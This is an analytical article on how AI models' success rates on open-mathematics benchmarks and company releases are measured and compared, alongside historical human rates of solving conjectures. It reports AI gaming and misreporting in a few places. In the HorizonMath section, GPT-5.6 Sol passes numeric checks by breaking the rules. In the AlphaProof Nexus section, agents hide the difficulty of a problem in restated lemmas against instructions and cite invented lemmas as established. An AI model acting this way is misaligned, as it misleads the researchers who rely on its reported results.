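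AI probably solves minor problems more often than notable ones, so a full review would lower AI's record too. But nobody can tell by how much until someone examines the unsolved problems just as strictly. Epoch AI publishes its removals with reasons, so a reader can at least put the two problems back and count again.

Another of Epoch AI's rules distorts the record in the opposite direction. Epoch AI says it removes a problem from the benchmark if a human solves it, but adds it to the headline chart if AI does. One problem was removed this way before the release, when a paper solved it after the board had accepted it. Anyone using the list to compare people with AI would therefore see AI's successes but miss some of the human ones. Epoch AI seems to have softened the rule since, because in August it labelled the M23 problem as solved by humans and left it in view.

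### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised people who used his website of Erdős problems as a benchmark, because the problems vary so much in difficulty. In August 2026 he picked the ones he considered most difficult and interesting, and Epoch AI turned them into a second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. It has 68 conjectures, drawn from 652 open problems.

Bloom chose problems for which a human proof or disproof would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He had no target number and set no upper limit on difficulty. He included many, but not all, of the problems for which Erdős had offered large prizes, and many with no prize. In their paper on the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom call the choice "very personal and subjective" and admit a bias towards Bloom's favourite topics. Bloom also sits on the board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, so both of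 Epoch AI's lists partly reflect his taste.

Bloom gave Epoch AI a rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The unit distance conjecture is one of them.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair test. Only an undecidable conjecture would be impossible to solve.

Adamczewski and Bloom give each model $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. The model has no internet access, but it has mathematical software and copies of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program called Comparator, which the developers of Lean maintain, then checks the submission on a separate, clean system. Comparator rejects submissions that cheat by redefining a term in the conjecture so that the statement becomes trivial, or by leaving in the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a temporary placeholder for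 a missing proof.

In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved Problem 74 at a cost of $218 and proved Problem 126 at a cost of $247. Problem 126 is about the prime factors of the sums you get by adding every pair from a set of n whole numbers. Astra proved that the number of different primes that must appear grows faster than the logarithm of n.

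The score could easily have been 4%. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices at the time of the run, so Epoch AI measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, and it used $405 of it to disprove Problem 1. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. But Astra's budget display was wrong during the run, and it might have spent the money differently if the display had been correct.

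Epoch AI then ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. This brought the number of solved conjectures to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Since the disproof of Problem 1 came from the official run, the extra runs added only two new problems, 548 and 571.

Those two problems are substantial. Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points and links. According to the conjecture, a graph with n points and at least (k − 1)n/2 + 1 links contains every tree with k links, where a tree is a connected network without loops. Problem 571 concerns the maximum number of links a graph with n points can have while avoiding a fixed pattern. The goal is to find, for each fraction from 1 up to 2, a pattern that makes this maximum grow like n to the power of that fraction.

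According to The Decoder, Terence Tao estimated in January 2026 that AI could solve about one or two percent of all open Erdős problems with minimal human help. By September, Astra had solved a slightly larger share of the problems that Bloom considered the hardest and most interesting.

The 17 conjectures that Epoch AI listed as solved on 29 October include results from Epoch AI's extra attempts and solutions by other people and companies, who used whatever budgets they had. The total is therefore not a score for any model.

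### Formal Conjectures

Somebody has to translate the problems into Lean before a benchmark can use them. Google DeepMind maintains an open-source collection of such translations, Formal Conjectures, which supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

One problem in this collection can have several statements, so counting statements can overstate how many problems were solved. The Google DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously settled only four. It settled two of the three parts of another problem. A different problem referred to the "density" of a set, a term with more than one technical meaning. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a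 third version is still open.

The agent had nine, seven or four successes, depending on how one counts. Bloom dealt with this by choosing the version of each problem that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

### Lists that AI helped to compile

Choosing problems by hand is slow, so other groups have used AI for part of the work. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI built *OEIS Open* from conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. Google DeepMind researchers had asked their company's Gemini model to pick 500 of 2,649 open conjectures that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated theorem-proving. Another Gemini-based agent translated the 500 into Lean, and the researchers dropped eight for technical reasons, leaving 492.

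An AI model chose these problems partly because they looked suitable for AI. They also come from a narrow source, because one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the problems, the encyclopedia lists no literature on the underlying sequence.

AI does much better here. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%, with $50 for each. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of a random sample of 100 with $200 for each. The share solved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. A few of the successes are doubtful, because a second checking program found an unusual defect in the Lean statements of five conjectures. It also accepted two proofs the first program had rejected. Together, these changes leave Opus 4.8 with 144 solutions.

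Wang and colleagues also used AI agents to search for problems, but human experts then cut the list down. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, including ten with known solutions for comparison. The task in most is to find an exact formula for a number that people can calculate only approximately. One such number is an integral from physics, roughly 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

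The verifier for these problems requires agreement to about 20 digits, which is strong evidence that a formula is right but not a proof. A bigger difficulty is that a model can get the digits without finding a formula, by calculating the integral numerically or typing in the decimal. Wang and colleagues use a language model to check for this. In one set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules, and only 10 that passed both checks. Without the second check, its score would have been six times as high.

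The best score on HorizonMath is 11.5% (13 of 113 problems), by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. People had already solved seven of those 13. On the 103 unsolved problems, the model scored 5.8% (6 problems), which is the number to compare with other benchmarks of open problems.

HorizonMath also contains problems that may have no solution. One is to find three Latin squares of order 10, 10 × 10 grids in which every digit appears once in each row and column. When any two of the grids are overlaid, all 100 pairs of digits must appear. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but Wang and colleagues put the problem in the lowest of their three levels for unsolved problems, which is for those they think AI can probably solve soon.

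Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found candidate questions for *OpenProblemBench* with a system that organises information from published papers. They then checked the literature for solutions and kept 82 problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Four AI models, rather than verifiers or Lean, judged each attempted solution. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 14.0%.

The four judges behind that average disagreed a lot. Two credited Astra with solving 9 problems, another with 13, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 15. GPT-5.6 Sol credited both of OpenAI's models with more solved problems than any other judge did, and each of the other five models with fewer. It may favour work that resembles its own, or it may be better at recognising good proofs and catching mistakes in bad ones. Li and colleagues can't tell which, because no human experts have marked the same work, and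 they warn that the judges may share errors.

Astra's scores also differed greatly between subjects, which the average doesn't show. With Qwen3.8-Max as the judge, Astra solved 8 of the 36 physics problems but only 1 of the 46 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how they chose the problems. They wanted solutions that are fairly easy to check, which favoured broad old conjectures in mathematics, including Goldbach's, and questions about extending a particular construction in physics. Astra's mathematics score of about 2% is close to its 3% on FrontierMath Erdős.

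### The same model on different lists

| Benchmark | Who chose the problems | Size | Check | Budget per problem | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Mathematicians proposed them; three editors approved them | 50 | Verifier, then a mathematician | Four runs of 1 million output tokens | No score per model |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | 68 | Lean | $300 and 72 hours | 3%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
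| OEIS Open, full set | Gemini | 492 | Lean | $50 | 30%, Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 |
| OEIS Open, random sample | Gemini | 100 | Lean | $200 | 44%, Claude Fable 5, August 2026 |
| HorizonMath | AI agents, then human experts | 113, of which 103 unsolved | Verifier and an AI rule check | One run at the model's output limit | 11.5%, or 5.8% of unsolved problems, GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 |
| OpenProblemBench | AI-assisted search, then its authors | 82, of which 46 in mathematics | Four AI judges | Up to 12 hours | 14.0% on average, GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 |

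Three models were tested on both of the Lean benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 solved 44% of the OEIS sample with $200 per conjecture, and none of Bloom's 68 problems with $300 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43% of the OEIS sample and none of Bloom's problems. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of the full OEIS set with $50 per conjecture, and none of Bloom's problems. Adamczewski worked on both benchmarks and gave the models similar tools, so nearly all of the gap must come from the problems.

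Some of the gap may come from Lean rather than the mathematics. Conjectures about whole-number sequences are easy to state in Lean, and their proofs probably need less of the advanced theory that Lean's library lacks. Most of the gap, though, is to be expected, because Gemini looked for problems that were not famous and that suited a machine, while Bloom looked for problems that many people had tried and failed to solve.

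The same model could therefore have solved 44% of the open problems on one list and none on another in the same month, so neither figure means much without the rule used to select the problems.

### Problems that neither kind of check can settle

The answer to some open problems is an explanation, which a computer can't easily recognise. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 such problems in a benchmark called qtBench.

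A solved example shows what they mean. There are five staircase paths from one corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the opposite corner that move only up and right and never drop below the diagonal. An algebraic calculation that seems to have nothing to do with paths produces the polynomial 1 + 2q + q² + q³, whose coefficients also add up to five. Each coefficient counts the paths that enclose a given number of whole squares between themselves and the diagonal. One path encloses no squares, two enclose one, one encloses two, and one encloses three. The same rule works for a grid of any size.

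A program can check that a proposed rule gives the right numbers, but a model could get those numbers by listing the paths in any order and assigning the values it needs. Even if the model proved in Lean that this always works, it would have explained nothing. Cainelli and colleagues asked experts for a formal test that separates natural rules from arbitrary ones, but received none. They therefore use a program to reject wrong answers and a language model to reject arbitrary ones, and leave the final decision to a mathematician.

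In much of mathematics, people often want to know why a statement is true as well as whether it is. Benchmarks with automatic checks can't reward a model for explaining why.

### What happens once solutions are public

Contamination means that a model has already seen the answers to a test, usually in its training data. A benchmark of open problems starts with very little contamination, but it gains more as problems are solved, because later models may learn the proofs that are put online. Solutions can appear quickly. Two of the 29 problems in qtBench already had published solutions by the time Cainelli and colleagues finished their paper.

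Epoch AI retires each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems once someone solves it. For FrontierMath Erdős, it plans to keep the full list but, when it compares models, leave out any conjecture that someone solved before a model's training data ends. It had not needed to leave any out by 29 October, because the most recent training data of any model it had tested ended in June, before anyone had solved any of the 68 conjectures.

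Filtering keeps the comparison between models fair, but it changes what the scores mean. If Epoch AI dropped all 17 conjectures on its October list, 51 would remain, and GPT-6 Astra would score zero on them because everything it solved would be gone. A newer model that solved two of the 51 would score 4%, close to Astra's original 3%. That result would be a considerable advance, because everyone who had tried to solve those 51 conjectures had failed, including OpenAI in October.

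Filtering also can't remove the ideas a model has learned from published proofs. Bloom chose his problems so that solving one doesn't immediately solve another, but a published proof of one conjecture about Sidon sets might contain the trick needed to prove the other six. A model that learned the trick from that proof would get full credit for using it. This is hardly cheating, since human mathematicians build on each other's work in the same way, but it would make a later model look more inventive than one trained before the proof was published.

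HorizonMath is easier for later models to memorise than the other benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues have published the problems, the checking programs and the six new solutions. Publishing these also makes their work easy to reproduce.

### The burden of writing a proof in Lean

A model that finds a correct argument scores nothing on FrontierMath Erdős unless it can also write the argument in Lean within the budget. Writing the Lean version can take far more work than finding the argument. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, and the Lean version that followed took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. It was so long mainly because the proof uses a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A paper can cite the theorem in a sentence, but the Lean version had to include a derivation from first principles.

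By this standard, the conjecture that first convinced many mathematicians that AI could do serious research would have been a very poor candidate for a $300 budget. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may greatly underestimate mathematical ability.

The size of the effect is unclear. The failed attempts ran out of money without an accepted proof, and they score the same whether the model had no idea or had a good idea but ran out of money while coding it. OpenAI's October release suggests that the gap between finding a proof and writing it in Lean can be wide even for a company with a lot of computing power, since most of its papers came without a complete Lean proof. But GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day. If models keep getting better at writing proofs in Lean, scores on Lean benchmarks will rise somewhat even if the models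 get no better at finding proofs.

Lean benchmarks also give no credit for partial answers that mathematicians value highly. A model would score zero on FrontierMath Erdős for proving that one of Bloom's conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture. Yet many specialists would regard that proof as the best result possible for now, because it would show that the problem is at least as hard as one that nobody knows how to approach.

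## How often does AI succeed when the failures are counted?

Suppose one company gives its model 20 open problems, another gives its model 5,000, and each model solves ten. If both companies announce only the ten solutions, outsiders can't tell that the first model solved half of its problems and the second solved one in 500. Choosing only famous problems distorts a comparison before anyone has attempted them, and leaving out the failures distorts it further because readers can't tell how many problems each model attempted.

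Tom Adamczewski points out in *OEIS Open* that when failures aren't reported, readers can't work out a success rate or the average cost of a solution. Of OpenAI's two large releases in 2026, only the later one included the number of problems attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

### The ten results of August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presents "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra. The model proved, for example, that some groups are non-sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets can't approximate them. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 each.

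Willison (2026) objected that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. He took the $2,000 to be the price of each solution, but his objection holds even if it wasn't. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and added that it hadn't spent much on any of them. Zvi quotes the admission in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, but Brown didn't say how many problems there were. If OpenAI tried 100 problems at $200 each to get ten solutions, each solution cost $2,000, and if it tried 1,000 at the same price, each solution cost $20,000.

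People soon got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove that non-sofic groups exist, using only the ordinary chat interfaces. Zvi concludes that older models could have solved some of these problems earlier if anyone had asked. That is probably right, so counting announcements can also understate what AI can do. But the people who asked Sol and Fable already knew that an AI could solve the problem. A model should do much better on ten problems that another model has just solved than on ten problems from the original list.

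OpenAI originally said that the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. Scientific American reports that experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's page now describes the problems only as "long-standing".

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an evaluation of an unreleased model, along with the number of problems it had given the model. That number was roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and grouped them into 372 "result families". A family can contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. The company had expanded its evaluations because its existing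 mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for the model.

Most of the results came from a fixed procedure in which one AI agent received one prompt. Zvi quotes an instruction to the model that, even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. The exceptions to the procedure include the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of geometric objects.

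The simplest success rate is 372 divided by 4,000, or about 9%. But OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, and special cases for another 27%. Stricter definitions of success give lower rates:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result family | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
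| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The strictest definition of success would count only full solutions with a complete Lean proof. If full solutions were as likely as the other results to have such a proof, about 98 problems, or 2.5%, would meet this definition.

The 9% is inexact because it divides the number of families by the number of problems, and one family might answer several of the 4,000 problems. OpenAI also published only results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The model may have solved other problems that are counted here as failures.

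The source of some of the problems is also unclear. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. If so, some of them may have suited the model, and its success rate on problems posed by people could be lower.

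Some evidence suggests that the model did better on the more important problems. Leech and colleagues report that the release covers 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI posed all 500, that is a rate of 18%, against about 8% for the other 3,500. The gap could exist because famous problems are stated more clearly or have more literature for a model to build on. The publication threshold could also explain it, since minor solutions were more likely to go unpublished.

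Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. The number of failures alone gives only an average success rate. With a list of the problems, other people could see which fields the model did poorly in and test other models on the same problems.

OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, was again a short list of successes. It listed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast an algorithm can solve a basic logic problem, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is part of a Millennium problem. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Outsiders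 therefore can't yet tell whether to count it as a success.

### Why the rate fell from 45% to 9%

OpenAI said in September that its unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Leech and colleagues attribute a 45% success rate to the company's earlier announcement, but they don't say how many problems that rate is based on.

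If the 45% and the 100 solutions describe the same set, that set contained about 220 problems. Suppose the 4,000 problems in October included those 220, and the 372 families included all 100 solutions. The model would then have produced 272 results from the other 3,780 problems, a rate of about 7%. The overall rate could therefore fall from 45% to 9% just because OpenAI added problems on which the model succeeded less often.

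OpenAI may also have made several attempts at each problem in the smaller set, or used a looser definition of "solved". Without the September list, nobody can tell how much of the gap each of these explains. The drop is not evidence that the model got worse.

### Errors and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, Retraction Watch reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

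Three manuscripts out of 722 is only 0.4%, but the number of known errors depends on how many people have looked for them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof, which still made up more than half of the total at the end of November.

When a model fails on most problems, even a careful check can let through many wrong proofs. Suppose OpenAI's review mistakenly accepted 1% (an invented figure) of about 3,600 failed attempts. The release would then contain about 36 false results. A false result can't have a valid Lean proof of the right statement, so nearly all 36 would be among the roughly 216 families without a complete Lean proof, and about one in six of those families would be wrong.

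Errors can also spread between papers, as they did in the three withdrawn manuscripts. One of the most celebrated results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance.

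A Lean proof removes most of this uncertainty about the result, but it can leave doubts about the manuscript. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one. The problem can therefore still be counted as solved, even though the paper can't yet be counted as correct.

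### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind reported from the start how many problems its system had attempted. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. The system starts with a file containing a theorem and a placeholder for the proof. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro then edit the file, using Lean's error messages to guide each new edit.

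In the strongest version, the agents share a pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks the proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agents mostly continue working on the highest-ranked ones. They can also send a small gap in a proof to AlphaProof, an older system that Google DeepMind trained to prove Olympiad-level theorems.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran this version on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean. They stopped each search after 3,000 episodes, or working sessions, if it had not found a proof. This version solved nine of the statements, or 2.5%. It also solved 44 of 492 conjectures, or 8.9%, from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of number sequences. People then checked that the Lean statements of the solved conjectures matched the originals.

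They also examined a random sample of the failures. The agents often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even after explicit instructions not to. For several problems, the best attempts relied on invented lemmas that the agents described as established results. They could have announced the nine solutions without reporting these failures, which help explain what the system is bad at.

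One of their comparisons does have selection bias. A much simpler version, without the shared pool or AlphaProof, also solved all nine Erdős statements, at a higher cost on the harder ones. But they tested it only on those nine. It might also have solved some of the 344 statements that the stronger version failed on, so the test can't show which version solves more problems.

### What the failures cost

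Most published prices cover only the successful attempts. *OEIS Open* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the same 492 OEIS conjectures at an average cost of about $10 each. Each attempt had a $50 limit, and the model failed on the other 345. If every failure used its full budget, the failures cost $17,250 and the successes about $1,470, which brings the cost per solution to about $127, nearly 13 times the published average.

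OpenAI's three hours need the same adjustment. If failed attempts in October took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each published family and 51 hours for each full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of one result at $100 to $1,000, so a full solution would cost about $1,700 to $17,000 with the failures included. That still seems cheap for a solution to a problem specialists care about. But failed attempts may well have run longer, because a successful one can stop once it has a proof.

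### Trying again

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, the chance is 5% for one attempt, 19% for four and 64% for 20. A company that runs 20 attempts and reports only that its model solved the problem makes the model look reliable when each attempt has only a 5% chance of success.

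Attempts by the same model aren't independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems and no chance of solving the other 90. Its average success rate is 5%, but more attempts soon stop helping because it can only ever solve those ten.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved if every problem has a 5% chance | Problems solved if ten have a 50% chance and 90 have none |
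|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 19 | 9 |
| 20 | 64 | 10 |

The OEIS results look much more like the last column. Opus 4.8 solved 30% of the conjectures for up to $50 each. The trend in *OEIS Open* is a gain of only about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so ten times the money would bring the model to about 40%, with most of the extra spent on conjectures it still can't solve. If that money bought ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance on every conjecture, the model would solve 97%.

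Later attempts can also build on earlier ones. In AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that ends a session without a proof leaves a note on what it learned, and later sessions continue the unfinished work. The 3,000 episodes are therefore more like one long attempt than 3,000 separate ones.

OpenAI's work on the ten First Proof problems is even harder to fit to the formula. OpenAI used a model that was still in training, which solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. The chance p was therefore changing between attempts, and people were using the failures to improve the next try. This is a good way to solve problems, but it makes "five out of ten" the result of the whole project rather than a single model's success rate.

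### Why the rates don't form a ranking

| Test | Solved | Rate | What counted | Known effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 10 of an unknown number | Unknown | A solution or substantial progress | About $200 per solution |
| OpenAI, October | 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | A full or partial result worth publishing | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | A Lean proof of a checked statement | Up to 3,000 episodes per statement |
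| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 44 of 492 | 8.9% | A Lean proof of a checked statement | About $10 per solution |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OEIS | 147 of 492 | 30% | A Lean proof | Up to $50 per conjecture |

Claude Opus 4.8 is clearly not three times as good at mathematics as the OpenAI model that proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, although its success rate was three times as high. Opus worked on a list that deliberately left out famous problems, while OpenAI's list included some of the best-known questions in mathematics. The standards of proof also differed, since a correct argument without Lean code could count for OpenAI's model but not for Opus.

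The same system can have very different success rates on different sets of problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues also gave AlphaProof Nexus four open problems in algebraic geometry, and it solved two, one of which had been open for about 15 years. Its success rate was 50%, compared with 2.5% on the Erdős statements. With only four problems, however, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 93%.

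Only the last two rows of the table come close to a fair comparison, because they use the same Lean statements at a similar cost. Opus solved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, with much simpler software around the model. It was also about three months newer than the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so we can't attribute the gap to the software alone. People reviewed the statements of the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus solved, but Adamczewski didn't repeat this for the new solutions, so a few of them may depend on faulty translations into Lean.

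*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating Google DeepMind's result of 13 out of 700 Erdős problems as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that were already in the literature.

OpenAI had already made this mistake in public. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at the company, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers. GPT-5 had therefore succeeded ten times at literature search but had produced no new mathematics. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the exchange.

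### Does one great proof make the denominator irrelevant?

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Nobody asks human medallists how many problems they failed to solve. Mathematicians publish their theorems but seldom mention the years they spent on something that didn't work, so we can't calculate their success rates either.

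This reply is right if the question is whether AI can solve a problem of a certain difficulty. Nobody produces a correct 199-page proof by luck, however many other problems they try. One success also resolves any forecasting question about when AI will first solve a problem on a list.

The reply is weaker for results that a blind search might find, such as some counterexamples, because a model that makes thousands of attempts may eventually find one by luck. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, so such luck can't explain most of them. The reply also assumes that the proof is correct. Over thousands of attempts, a model has many chances to produce a convincing but wrong proof, and the error may go unnoticed unless Lean or a careful reader checks it.

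One great proof is little help in predicting what AI will solve next, how much it will cost, or whether someone with an ordinary subscription could do the same. The October statistics suggest that that model, with that procedure, has about a 6% chance of fully solving a problem picked at random from OpenAI's 4,000. But they are a poor guide to any particular problem once someone uses a newer model, spends far more, or brings in an expert.

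## How fast do humans solve the same problems, and what does that imply?

To predict whether AI or a human will solve a problem first, a forecaster needs both AI's success rate and the human hazard rate, which is the chance that humans solve a still-open problem in a given year. Two studies put the human rate for famous conjectures at about 0.6% and 1% a year. For the Erdős problems, it may have been as high as 10% a year just before AI began contributing solutions.

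### How long famous conjectures stay open

AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when mathematicians had posed and resolved each one. In 2020 it marked those whose status had changed. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports the results.

Nobody knows how much longer the conjectures that are still open will last, but leaving them out would make people look much faster than they are. AI Impacts therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age, it calculates the share of conjectures solved at that age among those that reached it unsolved. If 50 conjectures reach their tenth year and people solve one of them that year, the estimated share still open falls by a fiftieth. A conjecture that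 is 30 years old and still open counts only towards the estimates for the first 30 years.

The resulting curve closely fits a model in which each open conjecture has a constant chance of about 0.6% a year of being solved. At that rate, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, and the average wait for a solution is 169 years.

Hisano and Sornette (2012) also used Wikipedia in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. They found the dates they needed for 144 conjectures, 60 of which were settled by January 2012. The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, roughly in step with world population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians.

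When a list of conjectures keeps growing, most of them are recent, so those already solved are mostly ones that people solved quickly. Suppose people have a 1% chance per year of solving each conjecture, and the supply of new ones grows by 2% a year. The average conjecture then takes 100 years to solve, but those already solved took an average of 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 33 years. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists waits of 8 years for the Adams conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture. Its table covers only proved conjectures, so we can't estimate a rate from a table like this.

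The same assumptions predict one solved conjecture for every two open ones. This is very close to the data Hisano and Sornette used to fit their model, which had 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. Their best fit was a rate of 1% a year.

### Can these rates predict a particular problem?

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *New Scientist* in 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated a 50% chance that it would be solved by 2024, based on how long 18 solved problems had stayed open. Readers objected that those 18 were a biased sample. Hisano and Sornette checked the forecast with a larger dataset and got 41%.

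That figure seems too high even on their own model. A rate of 1% a year over the 53 years from 1971, when P versus NP was first stated, to 2024 gives 1 − e^(−0.53), or 41%. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years. If the rate is constant, those years don't affect the chance of a later solution, which was about 11% for the remaining 12 years. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year raises this only to 13%. P versus NP is still open, which is consistent with both forecasts.

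A constant rate is also doubtful. Hisano and Sornette tried three other mathematical forms and couldn't distinguish between them with their data. In one of these, the lognormal, the rate is about 1.1% a year for a 50-year-old conjecture but 0.6% for a 200-year-old one. We would expect such a fall if easier conjectures are solved first, so a single rate could overstate people's chances of solving the oldest problems.

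Both studies also relied on lists compiled with hindsight. A conjecture proved after three years may never get a name or a Wikipedia entry. Hisano and Sornette found signs that such conjectures were missing, because their data broke a limit that the growth in new conjectures should have imposed. Most of the conflict disappeared when they excluded conjectures proved in under 20 years. A rate of 1% is therefore probably too low for conjectures in general.

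Other biases would make the estimated rate too high. Bergal suggests, for example, that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Nobody has measured how large these effects are. The rates are reasonable for conjectures that are already famous, but a forecaster should allow for an error of at least a factor of two.

### Human records on named lists

A list published in advance avoids some of the hindsight. In 1900 David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. By the usual count, mathematicians fully solved nine of them in that time and settled another nine partly or in ways that some experts dispute. Three stayed open, and two were too vague to judge. Excluding the vague ones, mathematicians solved about 0.6% of the remaining open problems a year if only full solutions count, or 1.9% if partial and disputed ones count too.

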